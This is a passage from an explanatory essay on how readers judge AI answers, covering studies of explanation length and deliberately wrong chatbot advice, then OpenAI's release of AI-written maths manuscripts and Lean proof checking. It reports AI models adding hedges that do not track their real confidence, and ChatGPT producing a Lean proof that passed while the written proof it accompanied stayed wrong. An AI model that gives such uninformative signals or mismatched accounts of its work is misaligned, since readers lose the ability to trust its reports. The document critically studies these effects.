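Longer explanations also made readers more confident in the answers, but no better at recognising wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Readers' AUROC was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none.

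This differs somewhat from the effect Reber and Schwarz found, because a long explanation takes more effort to read than a short one. Steyvers and colleagues think readers used length as a simple cue. Readers may also have trusted the model more because it offered reasons, which is sensible when they can judge whether the reasons are good, but most of these participants could not. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and chose their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

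### Advice that was wrong by design

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people still decline to answer a question when a chatbot is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, but did not see its name.

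The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment participants queried it live, and in the others they saw answers it had produced earlier. The table shows the results when mistakes carried no penalty.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
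| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

In experiment 3, access to the model reduced participants' right answers by 17 per hundred questions and increased their wrong ones by 47. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as answering questions they would have left blank. Experiment 4 shows that advice can affect people who haven't asked for it, so the result is relevant to search engines that display a generated answer above their links.

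Constantin's news report on the study, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026), lists three changes together: refusals to answer fell from 44 to 3 per cent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76. These figures come from different groups of people. The fall in refusals is from experiment 1b, the fall in accuracy is from several experiments combined, and the rise in confidence is from experiment 2, where refusals fell only from 17 to 1 per cent.

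The drop in refusals cannot fully explain the rise in confidence. Participants rated their confidence after every question, including those they declined to answer, so a group with more refusals should have a lower average. But even if every declined question had been rated zero, the average for questions answered without AI would have been only about 36.

People were more careful when money was at stake. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In experiment 3, this incentive raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2 to 8 per cent, and their accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent. They also consulted the model less often. But they still answered 76 per cent of the questions wrongly and lost an average of 6 cents per question, when declining every question would have lost them nothing. Participants without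 AI lost about half a cent per question. The people with AI answered far too often for the stakes, as did the four models that scored below zero when wrong answers carried a penalty.

### What the wrong advice can show

The advice was wrong by design, so the fall in accuracy is not an estimate of how chatbots affect people's accuracy in ordinary use. If the model had been right nine times in ten, participants who relied on it just as heavily would have done far better than those without it. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

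Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who stopped saying "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no good way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots right about films in the past has a reason to accept the next answer, and a confidence of 76 would then be reasonable even when the answer is false. The experiment would test judgement better if participants had first seen how often the model was right on similar questions. The researchers say it is unknown whether people would stop declining to answer to the same degree if the advice were usually correct.

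The experiments also do not show that fluency caused the effect, because the researchers did not compare polished advice with clumsy advice, or a chatbot with a human adviser. In an interview for IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro said that people normally move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, while these participants seemed to outsource their judgement. That comparison relies on earlier studies with different tasks, and people who do not know the colour of a cartoon turtle might well copy a human stranger's answer too.

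Whatever their reasons for trusting the model, participants in the study who would otherwise have admitted ignorance still ended up with a false opinion and felt fairly sure of it. A test of accuracy would miss this change. The paper was not yet peer reviewed when IBM reported on it, but the fall in refusals appeared in all five experiments.

### Hedges that inform and hedges that only lower trust

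A model can help readers in two ways by expressing doubt. If a chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, a reader who trusted it too much may become better calibrated, but the warning does not help the reader find the mistakes. If the chatbot adds the warning mainly to its wrong answers, the reader can tell which ones to check.

There is little direct evidence about which of these happens. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies of how an AI system's expressed confidence affects users, with an average of 151 participants. One compared "I'm not sure, but…" with "The answer is…".

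In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 participants read model explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each question appeared about equally often with each wording, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Readers still relied on it, and judged answers much less likely to be right after "I am not sure". Their AUROC was 54 to 57 per cent, a little below the 59 or 60 per cent for other readers given ordinary explanations. The researchers did not test this difference, but uninformative hedges could easily lower AUROC, because they raise and lower estimates at random.

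Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match was "not sure" at a confidence of 0.65 or less, "sure" above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" in between. As the earlier table shows, readers of these matched explanations were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Hedges that reflect the model's confidence can therefore make readers' trust more accurate as well as lower.

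The size of the improvement is less certain. No reader used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they had tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 65 per cent instead of 69, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. The instruction to sound unsure could also change the content of an explanation. In one case, GPT-3.5's explanation began by expressing doubt about the model's correct answer and ended by recommending a wrong one.

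Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge when to trust it, but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. A reader who is warned that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. The warning would be more useful to someone who can look the matter up or wait before acting, but the experiment did not test either case.

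### When the hedge is part of the style

This remedy depends on hedges that are informative, and a chatbot's choice of hedge often tells the reader little, as Liu and Cohan found. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, looked for a similar problem in longer texts by measuring how far their rhetoric exceeds their signs of support. The study compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model marked three things in each text:

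- rhetorical devices, such as rhetorical questions and groups of three parallel phrases;
- genuine signs of how well supported a claim is, such as "may" or a mention of the evidence;
- "performed" hesitancy, which sounds thoughtful or uncertain without making clear what is uncertain or why. An example might be a remark that an issue is deeply complex.

If a text has *r* rhetorical devices, *g* genuine markers and *h* performed ones per sentence, its divergence score is

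*rh* / (*g* + 1).

For example, a text of 100 sentences with 20 devices, 25 genuine markers and 10 performed ones scores 0.2 × 0.1 / 1.25 = 0.016. The models averaged 0.017, non-experts 0.012 and experts 0.009. The four models did not differ significantly from one another.

The score measures something narrower than its description suggests. A text with no performed hesitancy scores zero even if its rhetoric is extravagant, so "This drug works for everyone, works at once and works for ever" would get a perfect score. The score also depends only on wording, so a well-supported essay and an invented one could score the same.

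Most of the difference between models and experts seems to come from performed hesitancy. The models used 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, twice the experts' 0.057, which is close to the ratio of their scores. The models wrote more groups of three (7.1 per text compared with 3.7) but asked fewer rhetorical questions (2.3 compared with 5.6), so the totals for these two devices were almost equal. Bakhshi's results are therefore better evidence that models use empty hedges than that they use too much rhetoric.

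Even this conclusion depends partly on the prompt, which told the models, but not the human authors, to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have increased it, since a model can comply by adding a sentence about how difficult the question is. The marking was also not fully checked against human coders.

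If empty hedges are common, readers could lower their trust in right and wrong answers alike, as the readers of the randomly worded explanations apparently did. Or they could learn to skip hedges, and then miss the few that matter. Unkelbach's participants learned to reinterpret ease of reading because they found out during training which statements were true. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they have much less chance to learn how well a chatbot's hedges predict its errors.

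## Mathematical manuscripts with and without machine-checked proofs

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer often has little besides the text to judge it by. In mathematics, a computer can also check a proof written in a suitable formal language, however well or badly the accompanying paper reads. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Only some of the results came with such a proof.

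### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and warned that some results without formal proofs could contain issues. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts had proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That is about 42 per cent, but the figure counts main results, so a manuscript with a formal proof may still contain other claims without one.

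The total had dropped to 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Other errors could spread in the same way. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed.

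Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of formalised results at about 42 per cent. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. Nobody seems to have published how many of the manuscripts independent experts have confirmed.

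One of the most important results has better support than most. A 199-page paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.) Leech and colleagues report that the result has a Lean proof and that someone else has repeated the check.

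The quality of a manuscript's writing is a poor guide to whether its mathematics is correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", according to Infobae, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Such a manuscript may still have a valid formal proof. Chatbots usually cause the opposite problem, since they write well about things they get wrong, so a well-written manuscript may contain a sign error.

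### From prose to a checked proof

A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even as follows. If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some integers *m* and *n*. So *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. In Lean, an author first defines "even", then states the theorem and proves it:

```
def IsEven (x : Int) : Prop := ∃ k : Int, x = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (a b : Int) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
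    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Int.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line means that an integer *x* is even if there is an integer *k* with *x* = 2*k*. The theorem is that if *a* and *b* are even integers, then *a* + *b* is even. Everything after the first "by" is the proof. The two lines that begin with "obtain" use the assumptions to get integers *m* and *n* with *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*. The last line gives *m* + *n* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*, and proves this by replacing *a* with 2*m* and *b* with 2*n* and multiplying out 2(*m* + *n*).

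These commands are called tactics. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early model that wrote Lean proofs, and explains that each tactic turns the statement into easier ones until nothing is left to prove. Lean builds a complete proof from the tactics, with every small step written out. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks each step against the fixed rules of Lean's logic.

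Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel's job is much like confirming that a variable declared as an integer contains one. A proof that *a* + *b* is even consists of an integer *k* and a proof that *a* + *b* = 2*k*, and the kernel checks both parts. If a faulty tactic builds a bad proof, the kernel should reject it. The kernel could also have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and programmers have written independent versions that can check the same proofs.

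Suppose an author mistakenly writes *m* × *n* in the last line instead of *m* + *n*. The proof now requires 2*m* + 2*n* to equal 2*mn*. This is true when *a* and *b* are both 4, because *m* and *n* are then 2 and both sides equal 8. An author could write persuasively about that example, but Lean would still reject the proof because the equation fails for most other numbers. The kernel doesn't check the surrounding prose or who wrote it, so the result would be the same for a famous mathematician, a student or a language model.

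### When the formal statement misses the claim

The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose the author of the even-number proof makes one slip in the definition and lets *k* be a fraction:

```
def IsEven (x : Int) : Prop := ∃ k : Rat, x = 2 * k
```

Now every integer counts as even, including 3, because 3 = 2 × 1.5. The theorem about sums is still true, but only trivially. The same mistake would appear to settle a much harder question. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether every perfect number is even. With the faulty definition, the proof takes one line, since half of any integer is a fraction. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader would have to check the definition to find the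 mistake.

The zeta result is fairly safe from this problem. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A statement that relies on hundreds of new definitions takes much more work to inspect. They wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

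Readers also need to look for added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could add the axiom that every perfect number is even and then "prove" the theorem from it in one step. Lean also accepts the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both are easy to find because Lean can list all the axioms behind a theorem, including any use of "sorry". But someone has to ask for the list and decide whether the axioms are acceptable.

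Even when the formal statement is right, the proof in the paper may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the result passed the check, although the written proof was still wrong.

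They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. To control *m* derivatives of one function, the paper requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's claim at that point.

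Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code describes a solution, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but Lean has not checked the argument that readers learn from the paper.

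A formal statement may also match the paper but fall short of the public announcement. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics, exists, and presented this as part of another of the seven prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics website, objects that the proof establishes only "weak existence". The official problem description excludes this unless the author also proves further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but it quotes the rule, so readers can check the objection. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says the assessments by the physicists who handled the release mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. That check is necessary, but it can't show that the claims solve the prize problem.

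### Claims that no proof can settle

Most claims in medicine, history or law have no formal version that a proof could settle. Lean could check the arithmetic in the Sri Lankan trial of pesticide boxes, or prove, under certain assumptions, how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It could not check whether the researchers counted the cases correctly. A claim about who wrote a letter depends on the letter, and a court's decision that a driver took reasonable care depends on a standard that nobody has defined exactly.

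Someone could enter the facts as axioms, but the proof would then show only what follows from them. In these subjects, an automatic check usually has to compare a claim with its cited source, which is weaker because the source may be wrong.

### Who has the knowledge?

Even if the formal statement is right and the proof passes, it is not obvious that anybody has what Plato wanted, an account of why the opinion is true. Philosophers faced a similar question after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations, and a computer ran checks on them that were far too long to do by hand.

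In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem. He compared this reliance on a computer to the practice of an imaginary community on Mars, where mathematicians accept some theorems because a genius called Simon says they are true. We have much better evidence that computers are reliable, but this evidence comes from experience, as in physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem as proved has changed the idea of a proof to include a kind of experiment.

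Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). In his view, a person is entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, if she understands it and has no reason to doubt it. Her eyesight gives her access to the result but is not part of her justification. Similarly, someone who works through a long proof relies on her memory of the earlier steps without using facts about her memory as premises. Burge therefore thought that knowledge from a computer proof could be a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on experience.

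The comparison with memory is a good argument, because if relying on memory ruled out a priori knowledge, hardly any long proof would provide it. But Burge's principle is much harder to apply to a language model, whose text can look like the work of a rational source whether or not it is true. The three withdrawn manuscripts are also a reason for doubt, so his principle gives little support to accepting the unchecked manuscripts on the basis of their prose.

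Formal checking reduces Tymoczko's problem but doesn't remove it. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof had to trust programs written just for the four color theorem. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, a general proof checker already used on many other theorems. Nobody can survey all the steps of that proof either, but experts can inspect the small program that checks them.

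The checker itself probably does not have the knowledge. It would accept the one-line proof about perfect numbers as readily as the proof about sums, and nothing in it connects the word "even" with what people mean by it. People can learn from the checker as they can from a thermometer, though neither has beliefs.

The model has a better claim to knowledge if it ran Lean and revised its proof until the check succeeded, because its final answer then depended on a test it could have failed. A reliabilist could count that as knowledge, if a program can have beliefs. For a manuscript without a formal proof, the model's claim depends on how often its proofs are right, which is hard to estimate from the results OpenAI chose to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

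OpenAI has also taken different levels of responsibility for its model's results. In August it published ten results, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company takes responsibility for their correctness, although the model generated the arguments. According to Infobae, the October manuscripts were presented as raw research data.

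A reader who has inspected the definitions and axioms and knows that the proof passed the machine check has excellent reason to believe the theorem. She may still not know why it is true, and so lack the kind of account Plato asked for in the *Meno*. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted described publication as a first step towards human understanding of the results. Mathematicians would normally get that understanding from the paper, so it matters that the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof differ.
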